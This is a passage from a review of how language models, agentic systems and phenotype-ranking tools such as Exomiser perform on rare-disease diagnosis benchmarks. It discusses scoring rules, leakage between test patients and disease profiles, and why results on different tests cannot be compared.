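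Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a related effect when they removed resources one after another from Deep-DxSearch, their system that can search disease guidelines, medical literature and more than 150,000 patient records. Removing the patient records reduced accuracy on rare diseases the most, by 4.1 points, compared with 3.1 for the guidelines and 1.1 for the literature. They trained the system on three quarters of RareBench and tested it on the rest, so its scores there can't be compared with those of a model that wasn't trained on RareBench. On rare-disease patients from a hospital whose data wasn't used in training, it ranked the right disease first for 46.3%, barely ahead of the 45.1% for MAC, a system of cooperating language models.

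### Scores since 2024

Newer systems have raised the best scores on RareBench, but most had more help than GPT-4 did. The main results come from four studies.

*A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes RareSeek-R1, a model trained on hospital records, textbooks and case reports, and compares it with GPT-5 and Exomiser. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Haichao Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes RaDaR, which was trained on about 154,000 real and synthetic cases and is small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepRare, which searches the web and runs other diagnostic programs. Xueer Chen's system, CausalOdyssey, uses a language model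 to reorder a list that ordinary software has drawn up.

The table also includes LIRICAL, a phenotype-driven ranking tool whose developers collected the LIRICAL patients. DeepRare's overall score comes from the review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

| System | Patients | Help beyond the patient's findings | hit@1 | Longer list |
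|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,185 | None | 32.3% | 58.9% in first 10 |
| GPT-5 | 1,197 | None | 35.3% | – |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,196 | None | – | 55.0% in first 5 |
| RaDaR | 1,196 | Training on rare-disease cases | – | 53.9% in first 5 |
| RareSeek-R1 | 1,197 | Training on rare-disease cases | 39.2% | 57.7% in first 10 |
| CausalOdyssey | 1,122 | List of 30 diseases, two solved examples | 35.3% | 59.3% in first 10 |
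| DeepRare | 1,122 | Web search, similar cases, other diagnostic tools | 65.8% | – |
| Exomiser | 1,197 | No language model | 23.2% | 57.5% in first 10 |
| LIRICAL | 1,122 | No language model | 28.1% | 63.8% in first 10 |

GPT-5 scored only three points higher than GPT-4, but the scores aren't comparable, so the small gap isn't evidence of slow progress. GPT-4's score includes about a thousand unpublished Peking Union patients, and Yang, Huang and colleagues counted an answer only if it had exactly the same Orphanet code as the confirmed diagnosis. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and none of these studies tested the strongest general models of late 2026.

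The matching rule alone can change a score by more than the gap between most of these systems. Xueer Chen accepts any disease that shares an immediate parent with the correct diagnosis in Mondo, so "geleophysic dysplasia 1" could count for a patient with type 2. CausalOdyssey scores 35.3% under this rule, but the same answers score 25.6% with exact matching.

Small differences may also be due to chance. When Xueer Chen reran CausalOdyssey without parts that can't affect its ranking, hit@1 on the RAMEDIS patients moved by up to 2.4 points, because the language model doesn't give identical answers each time. The one-point gap between gpt-oss-120b and RaDaR is therefore weak evidence that either is better. Their similar scores do suggest that a good general model with no special medical training can match one trained on rare diseases, at least when both see only a list of findings.

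Software without a language model performs well, especially when a correct diagnosis anywhere in the top ten counts. Exomiser was 16 points behind RareSeek-R1 at hit@1 but level with it at hit@10. LIRICAL had a higher hit@10 than any language-model system with a hit@10 in the table. Haichao Chen and colleagues also tested LIRICAL on RareBench, where it had the highest hit@1 of all the systems they ran, including language models.

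### How DeepRare works

DeepRare has by far the highest score in the table, at 65.8%. Its language model runs the process and keeps a record of what it has found. The model can call separate programs that standardize the findings, search the medical literature, look for similar patients, or rank diseases with existing tools. DeepRare also accepts genetic data, but it had none on RareBench.

The system first gathers evidence and drafts a few possible diagnoses. It then searches for evidence for or against each one. If it rejects them all, it collects more evidence and tries again. Finally, it gives a ranked list of five diseases, with reasons and links to sources. *Nature* published the study in February 2026 as *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning*.

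Its scores vary a lot by source. Nguyen and colleagues list 73% for RAMEDIS, 70% for MME and 56% for LIRICAL, though the preprint gives MME as 70% in a figure caption and 78% in the text. The 57.18% in the preprint's abstract is an average over seven datasets, only four of which are from RareBench. The best language model without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, averaged 33.39% across the same seven datasets.

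GPT-4o graded the answers, and there is little sign that it inflated the scores. Eight specialists checked 240 cases and agreed with GPT-4o on 88%. In another 10%, they placed the right diagnosis higher than GPT-4o had, so its grading was stricter than theirs more often than it was more lenient.

A bigger worry is that DeepRare might find the published report of the patient it is being tested on, with the diagnosis in the title. The LIRICAL patients come from published case reports, and the system searches published literature and similar cases. Finding the report would raise its benchmark score but wouldn't help it diagnose a new patient. The preprint's scores don't show how often this happened, if at all.

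Haichao Chen and colleagues independently tested DeepRare on unpublished records from 211 newer patients at Peking Union. It ranked the right disease in its top five for about 32% of them. They could not fully reproduce the system because one of its tools was offline and only part of its collection of similar cases was public. They also found that it lost important details when it converted the records into HPO terms. So 32% is probably too low for the original system, but it is so far below the RareBench score of 65.8% that the RareBench score is unlikely to carry over to ordinary hospital records.

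The references DeepRare cites also need checking. Ten physicians reviewed its reasoning in 180 cases and accepted 95.4% of its references. But *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepRare's developers report made-up web addresses as a recurring fault, along with real sources about the wrong disease.

### How CausalOdyssey works

CausalOdyssey is the most useful of these systems for understanding candidate lists, because its developer varied the length of the list. A conventional program first draws up the list. Each finding adds points to the diseases linked to it through a gene, and findings with high information content add more. The program then lowers the score of any disease whose hallmark findings the patient lacks, and keeps the top 30.

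Gemma 4 26B, an open Google model, takes the findings and the 30 candidates and scores each candidate from 0 to 100. The final ranking weights the program's score at 60% and Gemma's at 40%, with a small bonus if Gemma cites a biological pathway that fits the disease. The prompt also contains two solved examples from other RareBench patients. Unlike the examples in dynamic few-shot prompting, these are not allowed to have the same diagnosis as the patient. For 51 patients, the filter missed an example with a closely related disease, but results for those patients were worse than for the rest, so this didn't inflate the overall result.

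Xueer Chen ran the system on all 1,122 patients with lists of 10, 30 and 50 diseases:

| Length of list | Right disease on the list | hit@1 | hit@1 when the disease is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 31.1% | 56% |
| 30 | 70% | 35.3% | 51% |
| 50 | 76% | 35.0% | 46% |

The last column is the third divided by the second. A longer list includes the right disease more often, but the system is less likely to pick it when it is there, and between 30 and 50 candidates the two effects cancel. Part of the decline occurs because patients whose disease appears only on the longer lists are harder to diagnose. But there was also a smaller decline among patients whose disease the program had already put first. The system kept it there for 87.8% of them with ten candidates and 85.1% with fifty. More wrong options make the choice harder, as expected from the exam studies.

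Unlike the list in RareBench's Task 3, a real shortlist may omit the right disease. With 30 candidates, it was missing for 340 patients, so Gemma could not choose it however well it reasoned. LIRICAL placed the right disease in its own top 30 for 183 of those patients, so the patient data often contained useful clues. A model that writes its own list isn't limited in this way, but it has to produce the disease's name from what it learned in training.

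The language model's contribution is also unclear. Adding Gemma to the program raised hit@1 from 22.7% to 35.3%, but the program alone reached 36.3% when Xueer Chen removed one term from its scoring formula. The version with Gemma did much better than this revised program on the metabolic diseases in RAMEDIS (43.6% against 27.6%) and much worse on the LIRICAL case reports (27.0% against 53.0%).

Some of the program's success on the LIRICAL dataset is circular. Curators write the HPO's descriptions of diseases partly from published case reports. For 199 of the 370 LIRICAL patients, the description of the patient's disease cites the report about that patient. CausalOdyssey's original program ranked the right disease first for 31.7% of those patients and 15.2% of the others. Any tool that relies on these descriptions, including LIRICAL and Exomiser, may have a similar advantage on RareBench.

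CausalOdyssey also suggests what a doctor should check next, but this feature failed. In a test that hid two of each patient's known findings, its suggestion matched a hidden finding 0.6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for a random finding typical of the top-ranked disease. A perfect suggestion would have put the right disease first for 11% more patients. Xueer Chen traces the failure to the disease descriptions. Only 37% of the findings doctors recorded appear in the description of the patient's own disease, so a program that bases its suggestions on those descriptions will often suggest checking the wrong things.

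### Why RareBench scores are high for rare diseases

Nguyen and colleagues pooled results from 15 studies of language models on rare diseases. The average hit@1 was 52.0% on RareBench and 21.7% on Phenopacket Store, the collection of published patients that Reese and colleagues used. Most of the RareBench results came from systems with extra help, which explains some of the difference. The rarity of the diseases also contributes, since about 29% of RareBench's diseases affect fewer than one person in a million, compared with 53% in Phenopacket Store.

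Rarity can't be the whole explanation. A third collection, MAC Medline, has about the same share of extremely rare diseases as RareBench, at 30%, but the best language models without extra help ranked the right disease first for 16% to 20% of its patients, against 32% to 46% on RareBench. Each of MAC Medline's 301 patients has a different disease, while a few well-described diseases account for many of the patients in RareBench. A model that can diagnose those few diseases therefore gets many RareBench patients right.

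## Language models against Exomiser on 5,213 published patients

Reese and colleagues compared seven language models with Exomiser, a phenotype-driven ranking tool, on Phenopacket Store, where language models score much lower than on RareBench. Their test included 5,213 patients with 378 genetic diseases from 726 publications, and the patients had an average of 16 HPO terms each. The earlier studies they reviewed had a median of 78 cases. Exomiser and the language models used the same phenopackets, without genetic data.

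Exomiser ranked the confirmed disease first for 35.5% of patients. The best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so for 23.6%.

| System | hit@1 | hit@3 | hit@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B (medical) | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B (medical) | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

The general-purpose models had similar scores. GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash all beat Meditron3-70B, the best of the three medical models, so their hit@1 scores lie between 19% and 23.6%. Medfound-176B named the right disease for only about 13 patients, but the version its developers had trained for diagnosis wasn't available, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of medical training.

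Exomiser did better than o1-preview because it listed the right disease more often. The right disease was missing from Exomiser's first ten diagnoses for 41.5% of patients, against 63% for o1-preview. Exomiser was no better at ordering its list, since when the right disease was in the first ten, it put that disease first 61% of the time and o1-preview did so 64% of the time. This pattern would be expected if a model can recognize a disease more easily than it can recall one, but the scores can't show whether o1-preview knew the diseases it left out.

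The *European Journal of Human Genetics* published the study by Reese and colleagues in April 2026. By then the tested version of o1-preview was 19 months old.

### Two earlier tests, with scores of 14% and 90%

Two studies from 2024 show how much a score depends on the test. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization*, asked five models to name the gene behind a patient's disease instead of the disease itself. GPT-4 did best: on 276 patients, it included the right gene in a list of ten 13.9% of the time and in a list of fifty 17.0% of the time. Reese and colleagues cite the top-ten result inconsistently, as 13.9%, 11.7% and 12.11%. The 12.11% figure is an average over different models and prompts, excluding answers too incomplete to count.

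Allowing GPT-4 forty more guesses raised its score by only three points. Kim and colleagues suggest that models either name the right gene early or can't name it at all. With the most detailed prompt, GPT-4 never named 88 of the 165 genes that caused the patients' diseases. It tended to name genes that researchers have written about a lot, and it put *FOXG1* in 22% of its ten-gene lists although that gene caused none of the patients' diseases.

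A few genes also account for many of the failures. Fourteen patients had changes in *TAF1*, which GPT-4 never suggested and older software found almost every time. Another 83 patients had changes in just 13 genes, and GPT-4 got fewer than 1% of these patients right even with fifty guesses. It scored 25% to 30% on the other three groups. Accuracy rose to 44.4% on 130 newer patients the team collected later, but the team found them by searching for gene names, which probably favored well-known genes.

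Flaharty, Hu and colleagues got the opposite result in *Evaluating large language models on medical, lay language, and self-reported descriptions* (2024), which used textbook-like questions about 63 genetic conditions. Each question listed three to five common symptoms and asked for the most likely condition, according to NIH's *Leading AI models struggle to identify genetic conditions from patient-written descriptions* (2024). GPT-4 answered 89% to 90% correctly. Reese and colleagues give the range as 81% to 89% and call it top-ten accuracy, but each question asked for only one condition.

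The same team asked real patients to describe their own conditions, and the best model identified only 21% of the conditions. Many of these patients had extremely rare diseases. Their phrasing also contributed to the low accuracy, which improved when the researchers wrote standard questions about the same diseases.

| Test | Source of the findings | Required answer | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
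| Flaharty and colleagues, textbook questions | Typical symptoms of 63 conditions | One disease | 90% |
| Reese and colleagues | Published patients | List of diseases, first ten counted | 36.8% |
| Flaharty and colleagues, patients' descriptions | Patients' own words | One disease | 21% |
| Kim and colleagues | Published and hospital patients | Ten genes | 13.9% |

GPT-4 produced both the highest and the lowest score in this table, so most of the difference must come from the tests. Someone writing a textbook question starts with the disease and picks symptoms that point to it. A real patient may lack several typical findings and have unrelated ones. Asking for a gene makes the task even harder. A model that recognized Bardet–Biedl syndrome, for example, would still have to choose among at least 22 genes that can cause it.

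### How Exomiser ranks diseases

Exomiser has a profile for each disease, a list of HPO terms that curators have collected from the medical literature. It compares the patient with every profile and sorts the results, so it doesn't need to recall anything.

The simplest version of this comparison looks for the best match for each of the patient's findings and averages the matches. If *P* is the set of the patient's findings and *D* the set in a disease's profile, then

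score(*P*, *D*) = (1/|*P*|) Σ max IC( *c*(*t*, *u*) )

where the sum runs over the patient's findings *t*, the maximum is over the disease's findings *u*, *c*(*t*, *u*) is the most informative HPO term that covers both, and IC is that term's information content.

A near match between a patient's symptom and a disease's profile still counts, but it scores lower than an exact match. Suppose a patient has focal-onset seizures and a disease's profile lists generalized-onset seizures. The closest term that covers both is *seizure*. If 1,852 of 9,260 diseases involved seizures, this match would score 1.6. If the profile instead listed focal-onset seizures, which only 463 of the diseases involved, the match would score 3.0.

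Exomiser builds on this kind of comparison. According to Haichao Chen and colleagues, it also uses data from animals with faults in the same genes, and it scores genes higher when they are close to one another in a network. This can help when a disease's profile lists few features. In normal use, Exomiser also searches the patient's DNA sequence for harmful changes. On 4,877 solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project, a British sequencing program, it ranked the right gene first 82.6% of the time. The phenotype-only test left out the DNA sequence, so the 35.5% result is a poor measure of how well Exomiser works in a genetics laboratory.

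### An uneven contest

Exomiser effectively has a candidate list of thousands of diseases. The list is too long for lucky guesses to matter, but Exomiser evaluates every disease on it, even those that appear in only one obscure paper. Unlike a language model, it can't return a made-up or misspelled disease name.

Exomiser can only name diseases in its fixed catalogue, but this hardly affected its results here because every patient had a genetic disease with an OMIM number. If some had had an infection, a drug reaction or a disease not yet described, Exomiser could not have named it, while a language model might have suggested the infection or the drug reaction.

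Language models also don't reproduce the same profiles from memory. *A systematic assessment of large language models’ knowledge of rare diseases* compared the findings that six models listed for rare diseases with the curated profiles. It used the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared terms divided by the number of distinct terms across both lists. The median was below 0.10 for every model, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.7. Two lists of 20 terms with three in common would score 0.08. The models did better when near matches counted, so some of the mismatch is due to wording.

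Exomiser's developers ran the comparison. Several of the study's authors belong to the Monarch Initiative, the research consortium that produces Exomiser, and some also helped build Phenopacket Store. They published their prompts and the models' replies, so others can check the work. An independent team also found that Exomiser outperformed an unaided language model on these patients, though by a smaller margin. The study's data are a bigger problem than its authors' ties to Exomiser.

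### Test patients inside the disease profiles

Curators used published case reports to build both the phenopackets and many of the disease profiles. A ranking tool may therefore be matching a patient partly to their own case report, as with the LIRICAL patients in RareBench.

Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap in a later release of Phenopacket Store. For 74.6% of patients, the profile of the correct disease cites the paper that reported the patient. On average, that paper is the only source for a third of the profile, and for 19.6% of patients it is the only source for the whole profile.

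The team then removed every profile entry whose only source was the patient's own paper and ranked the diseases again for 2,227 test patients. They ranked them with the similarity formula alone, with LIRICAL, and with Phenomizer, an older tool that adds a test of statistical significance to the formula.

| Ranking method | hit@1, full profiles | hit@1, patient's own paper removed |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity formula alone | 64.8% | 25.9% |
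| LIRICAL | 48.7% | 17.2% |
| Phenomizer | 44.8% | 12.2% |

Smaller profiles alone don't explain the drop. For 597 patients, Jiang and colleagues could compare deleting the entries from the patient's own paper with deleting the same number of similar entries from other sources. Deleting the paper's entries lowered Phenomizer's score from 42.4% to 19.4%, while deleting the others left it nearly unchanged at 43.1%.

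The correction is probably too harsh, though. It left 510 patients with no profile for their disease, which guarantees a miss. Many papers also describe several patients, and removing the whole paper discards what curators learned from the others, which a hospital with a new patient would have. The fairest figures come from the 135 test patients whose papers contributed only one patient to the collection. For them, Phenomizer's hit@1 fell from 55.6% to 34.8%, a relative drop of 37%.

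Nobody has published this correction for Exomiser, which also relies on HPO profiles. Its hit@1 score would only have to fall by 34% to match o1-preview's. The three methods in the table lost between 60% and 73%, and even the lower estimate of 37% would erase Exomiser's lead. Exomiser might lose less because it also uses animal data, but its published lead is still unreliable.

The language models may also have had an unfair advantage, because the same case reports could have been in their training data. Jiang and colleagues corrected only for the ranking tools' advantage. A report that appeared once among billions of pages of training data probably helps a model less than a profile helps software that can consult it during the test, but it could still help.

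### Later scores on the phenopackets

Two of the rare-disease models from the RareBench comparison have also been tested on this collection. Yang and colleagues ran RareSeek-R1 and Exomiser on the same 5,213 patients. Haichao Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR and counted a case as correct if the right diagnosis was among the model's first five.

| System | Help beyond the patient's findings | hit@1 | Longer list |
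|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser, original study | Disease profiles | 35.5% | 58.5% in first 10 |
| Exomiser, rerun by Yang and colleagues | Disease profiles | 27.0% | – |
| o1-preview | None | 23.6% | 36.8% in first 10 |
| RareSeek-R1 | Training on rare diseases | 21.0% | – |
| RareSeek-R1 with retrieval | The same training, plus a searchable database | 41.4% | – |
| RaDaR | Training on rare diseases | – | 48.2% in first 5 |

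Exomiser's score differs by 8.5 points between the two runs. The matching rule is a likely reason, because Yang and colleagues required an exact match in their main analysis and Reese and colleagues did not.

RareSeek-R1 trailed Exomiser by six points until it could search a database that links diseases to their findings, genes and known mutations. Searching the database raised its score by 20 points, nearly doubling it. But the database draws on the HPO and OMIM, so it may contain findings from the test patients' own papers. Some of the gain could come from the same circularity that helps the ranking tools.

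Haichao Chen and colleagues report that RaDaR beat every other language model and every ranking tool they tested, including Exomiser. This is hard to reconcile with the original study, where Exomiser placed the correct diagnosis in its first three for 46.3% of patients and in its first ten for 58.5%. Its figure for the first five was therefore probably about 50% or a little higher, above RaDaR's 48.2%. Exomiser must have done worse in the rerun, perhaps because the grading was different. RaDaR's developers trained it on about 49,000 published case reports and on synthetic patients they generated from disease profiles. They acknowledge that some test cases may have been in the training data.

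General models haven't shown an obvious improvement, but the newer tests were stricter, requiring models to name the exact OMIM entry in a short reply. On the 2,227 patients that Jiang and colleagues used, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, had a hit@1 of 16.6%. Eight smaller or older open models averaged 10.7%, and the best of them, Baichuan-M2-32B, reached 17.9%.

With full profiles, all three ranking methods did far better than these models. After the correction, the best models did about as well as LIRICAL and better than Phenomizer. The similarity formula alone still beat them all, at 25.9%. However, it often gives several diseases the same score, so its hit@1 depends partly on how the software breaks ties.

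Language models working alone have therefore not clearly overtaken Exomiser. RaDaR is the only one with a reported lead, and that lead depends on a rerun in which Exomiser seems to have done unusually badly. But Exomiser's lead on new patients would probably be smaller than the original 12 points, and could disappear. A strong reasoning model from late 2026, which none of these studies tested, might well be ahead.

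### Combining a language model with a ranking tool

A ranking tool and a language model tend to miss diagnoses in different patients. The tool has little to match when a disease has a sparse profile, but the model may have learned about the disease from textbooks. The tool may also find a disease in its catalogue that the model doesn't suggest.

Jiang and colleagues built a system in September 2026 that merges the two lists. Phenomizer supplies its first 100 diseases and the language model up to ten, and neither sees the other's answers. A disease in place *r* on a list gets 1/*r* points from it, and a disease that isn't on the list gets none. The combined score of disease *d* is

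*s*(*d*) = *w* × (points from Phenomizer) + (1 − *w*) × (points from the model)

where *w* is between 0 and 1 and differs from patient to patient. A small neural network chooses it from 39 measurements for each list, such as how rare the patient's findings are, whether the two lists agree, and how well the top diseases on each list fit the HPO profiles.

Suppose *w* is 0.55, which gives Phenomizer slightly more weight than the model. For the boy with geleophysic dysplasia 2, Phenomizer ranks the correct disease third and the model ranks it first, so the disease scores 0.55/3 + 0.45 = 0.63. Phenomizer's first choice isn't on the model's list and scores only 0.55, so the correct disease moves to the top.

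The network gets no information about which language model it is combined with, and the team trained it without data from the model under test or closely related models. With the corrected profiles, the combination reached an average hit@1 of 20.0% across the eight open models, compared with 12.2% for Phenomizer alone and 10.7% for the models alone. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it reached 21.8%. The gain doesn't depend on the correction, because with full profiles the combination reached 52.6%, compared with 44.8% for Phenomizer alone.

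These gains are less impressive than they look because Phenomizer was the weakest of the three methods after the correction. The similarity formula alone scored 25.9%, and of the combinations with the eight open models, only the one with Baichuan-M2-32B scored higher, at 26.4%. The experiment shows that a language model can improve a weak ranking tool, but not that it can improve the best one.

The right disease was on at least one of the two lists for 55.1% of the patient-and-model pairs, but the combination put it first for only 20.0%. Much of the combination's benefit came from checking the candidates against the disease profiles. When the team removed those measurements, the average fell to 17.8%.

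Combining a language model with another tool can also lower accuracy when one is much better than the other. On the metabolic patients in RAMEDIS, MedGemma-27B had a hit@1 of 46.0% alone and 41.8% combined with Phenomizer, which scored 15.5% alone. Averaged over all eight models, though, the combination raised hit@1 from 25.7% to 35.7%. A fixed formula that needed no training did about as well, at 35.6%.

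Lee, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *LA-MARRVEL*, added a language model to a gene-ranking system and put the right gene first 12 to 15 percentage points more often than established methods did. The system also uses genetic data, so this isn't a phenotype-only result. The team attributes most of the gain to prompts that state the findings of the patient and of each candidate disease, instead of giving only the disease's name.

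Knowing where a suggestion came from may be as useful to a doctor as knowing its rank. When Jiang and colleagues' system put first a disease that Phenomizer had ranked second to tenth, it was right 52.7% of the time. When the disease was outside Phenomizer's top hundred and only the language model had proposed it, the system was right 10.3% of the time. Those suggestions also come without a list of matching findings for the doctor to check.

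## RareArena and MIMIC-RD: fuller case reports and hospital records

The phenopacket tests give a model a short list of findings that a curator has chosen. A real patient's file also includes the order in which symptoms appeared, laboratory values and failed treatments, along with much that is unrelated to the disease. Two benchmarks come closer to that file and also give the model no candidate list. RareArena uses published case reports as running text, and MIMIC-RD uses very long lists of findings taken from hospital notes.

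### One kind of case report, two stopping points

For *RareArena*, Haichao Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used an automated pipeline to collect rare-disease cases from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. The model reads the first part of a case and names the disease. According to the same group's RaDaR paper, this text ends before any diagnostic test in the screening task and just before the final diagnosis in the confirmation task, so the confirmation text can include test results. Diagnostic tests include genome sequencing for a genetic disease and a search for the microbe behind an infection.

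For the boy with geleophysic dysplasia 2, the screening version would describe his short stature, small hands, narrowed windpipe and thickened heart valve. The confirmation version might add that sequencing found a disease-causing change in *FBN1*. The model would then no longer have to think of the disease from the symptoms alone, because changes in that gene cause only a handful of diseases, and his narrowed windpipe and small hands make it much easier to tell which one he has.

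GPT-4o scored highest of the ten models in the original test:

| | Screening | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 49,760 | 22,901 |
| Diseases | 4,597 | 3,522 |
| GPT-4o, hit@1 | 33.1% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o, hit@5 | 56.9% | 85.9% |
| Right disease not in GPT-4o's first five | 43.1% | 14.1% |

With the fuller text, GPT-4o missed the disease entirely about a third as often. When the right disease was among its first five, it also ranked that disease first more often, 75% of the time compared with 58% in screening. The whole 31-point rise in hit@1 can't be attributed to the extra information, because the confirmation task has fewer than half as many cases and covers fewer diseases. Scoring the same patients at both stopping points would show how much the test results contribute.

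Still, a case-report score is hard to interpret without knowing whether the text included test results. A doctor who orders a test for one particular microbe has already thought of the infection, so a model that names it after reading the result adds nothing. But a doctor can order sequencing, which covers thousands of genes at once, without a specific disease in mind, so help with reading the result is useful. The 33.1% is nevertheless the better guide to whether GPT-4o would have suggested the disease before anyone tested for it.

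Even the screening text probably makes diagnosis easier than it would be at a first visit. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* notes that doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, and the wording may hint at it. A doctor who knows that the boy has an *FBN1* disease will mention that his lenses are in place, which a doctor who didn't suspect one might never check. Two physicians reviewed RareArena cases for text that leaked the answer, but they could spot a stated diagnosis more easily than a selection of facts that pointed to it.

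### Newer models on RareArena

Haichao Chen and colleagues later ran newer models on 12,938 held-out RareArena cases. In screening, RaDaR included the right disease in its first five answers for 42.5% of cases, compared with 38.4% for gpt-oss-120b, 35.5% for DeepSeek-R1 and 28.5% for Baichuan-M2. RaDaR also led in confirmation, with 70.3%.

All of these scores are well below GPT-4o's in the original test because the team made the test harder, not because the newer models are worse. The original scoring could accept a broad parent category, but the new rule accepts an umbrella term only if it covers fewer than ten diseases. The held-out set also has at most three cases per disease, which gives the most obscure diseases more weight.

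GPT-4o did the original grading, including that of its own answers. Its grades for first answers matched two clinicians' grades more closely (kappa 0.95 and 0.97) than the clinicians' grades matched each other (0.89), so bias toward its own answers is unlikely to have made much difference.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RareDxR1*, counted only exact names and synonyms as correct. GPT-4o's hit@1 on their 1,025 test cases was 41.7%. They drew these cases from a pool of 22,896, almost exactly the size of the confirmation set, on which GPT-4o had originally scored 64.2%. If the pool is that set, the 22-point drop comes from a different sample and a stricter scoring rule.

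The paper's own 14-billion-parameter model, RareDxR1, reached 55.5% after training on 20,901 other RareArena cases. For the 52 test patients whose diseases didn't appear in those training cases, its first ten diagnoses included the right one half the time, compared with 29% for DeepSeek-R1. The paper concludes that the model has learned the general logic of diagnosis. That may be part of the explanation, but the training also included questions and answers about rare diseases from OMIM and Orphanet, so it may well have covered these patients' diseases without including a case of them.

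*Rare-Disease Diagnosis on the ZebraMap Multimodal Case Report Dataset* criticizes RareArena for mainly testing prompted language models, without comparing them to a strong text-search or conventional machine-learning system. A program that looked up the most similar old case report might do fairly well, but readers can't tell from RareArena's scores.

### How MIMIC-RD found its patients

Researchers often look for rare-disease patients in hospital records by searching for billing codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct ICD equivalent. Hospitals have to file patients with these diseases under broader or vaguer codes, so a search for the disease by code misses them.

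The team instead searched the notes of 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, a large research collection of de-identified hospital records. RDMA, a tool built on a language model, picked out possible rare diseases in the notes, checked whether each was a rare disease, and matched it to an Orphanet entry. The team ran RDMA twice, once at a setting that gives nearly the same output each time and once at a looser setting that finds more candidates.

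The tool flagged 223 patients. Four medical students read each mention in context and decided whether the patient had the disease. The team kept the mentions on which at least three students agreed, which left 145 patients with 120 different diseases. The students agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.71). But they reviewed only what the tool had found, so nobody knows how many rare diseases it missed among the other 777 patients.

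The same tool extracted the patients' findings from their discharge summaries and converted them to HPO terms. The paper describes no human check of this step, although GPT-4 was poor at a similar task in RareBench. The models under test receive only the list of HPO terms, not the summaries, and name the ten most likely rare diseases.

### What 128 findings do to the task

The lists in MIMIC-RD average 128 findings, roughly ten times as many as in RareBench. Clinicians recorded far fewer, a median of 15 terms per patient, for 2,814 patients in the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US program for people whom other doctors could not diagnose. Shyr, Hu and colleagues (2026), who report this figure in *An artificial intelligence framework for end-to-end rare disease phenotyping from clinical notes*, warn that a long list of true but unhelpful terms can obscure the informative ones.

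Scoring by information content shows how that can happen. Suppose nine of a patient's findings fit the right disease and score 5 points each, for a total of 45. If a wrong disease fits thirty common findings, such as fever, fatigue and nausea, at 2 points each, it scores 60 and ranks higher. A language model doesn't add up points this way, but it also has to work out which of the 128 findings belong together.

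Many of the listed findings may have nothing to do with the rare disease. A discharge summary covers the whole hospital stay, including complications and the side effects of treatment, and a patient with a rare blood disorder may have been admitted for a broken hip. An expert given only the list might also struggle to diagnose the disease, but no doctors took the test.

| Model | hit@1 | hit@5 | hit@10 |
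|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.3% | 30.3% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 18.6% | 27.6% | 34.5% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 13.8% | 24.8% | 31.0% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 11.0% | 17.9% | 25.5% |
| Mixtral 70B | 7.6% | 15.2% | 20.7% |

These are percentages of the 145 patients. The top two models differ by one patient at hit@1. OpenBioLLM did clearly worse than Llama 3.3, but it builds on the older Llama 3, so its medical training may not be the cause.

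Some patients have more than one rare disease, so the paper also scores all 192 recorded diseases separately, which gives Llama a hit@10 of 40.1%. The per-disease and per-patient figures are hard to reconcile, because Llama's first answers matched 39 of the 192 diseases but only 28 of the patients, and a first answer normally names one disease. Either some of the 192 entries are near-duplicates, or a patient counted as a hit only when the model found all of their diseases, which would make the per-patient scores in the table too low.

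Eiz AlDin and colleagues argue that most misses came from poor ranking rather than missing information, because patients typically shared at least one finding with the profile of their disease. For a patient with 128 findings, one match is very weak evidence that the information was sufficient, since a single finding can fit more than a thousand diseases. They also found that the models did better on patients with more of the typical findings of their disease, which suggests that information was often lacking.

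The team tested only five models, all of them open, and none was a leading model even when the paper came out in January 2026. It also didn't rerun the test with shorter lists. The low scores could come from the length of the lists, extraction errors, the diseases themselves or the choice of models, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

### Giving the model the full text

The RaDaR study is a better test of what a list leaves out, because it described the same hospital patients to the model in both forms. The table shows the model's hit@5.

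| Hospital | Patients | Full text | Findings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union, Beijing | 211 | 66.9% | 35.1% |
| Xuanwu, Beijing | 35 | 72.6% | 28.6% |
| Xijing, Xi'an | 27 | 84.1% | 55.6% |

RaDaR lost 28 to 44 points when it had only the findings. Haichao Chen and colleagues attribute the advantage of full text partly to extraction errors and partly to details that HPO terms don't capture. In RareBench's physician study, GPT-4 did slightly better with a list of findings than with the record, so a good list may lose little, but automatic extraction seems to lose a lot. MIMIC-RD's scores are therefore a poor guide to how models would do with the notes themselves.

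Some of the benefit may also come from hints that a list of findings would leave out. The team cut each record just before the first explicit mention of the diagnosis, but the earlier text could still mention a drug used mainly for that disease or a referral to the right specialist.

Messy text is therefore not always harder for a model than a tidy list. Whether hospital text is harder than a published case report depends on the model. Deyang Jiang and colleagues ran the same models on their RareArena cases and on 590 patients from MIMIC-IV, this time with the clinical notes as input. These are most of their hit@1 scores:

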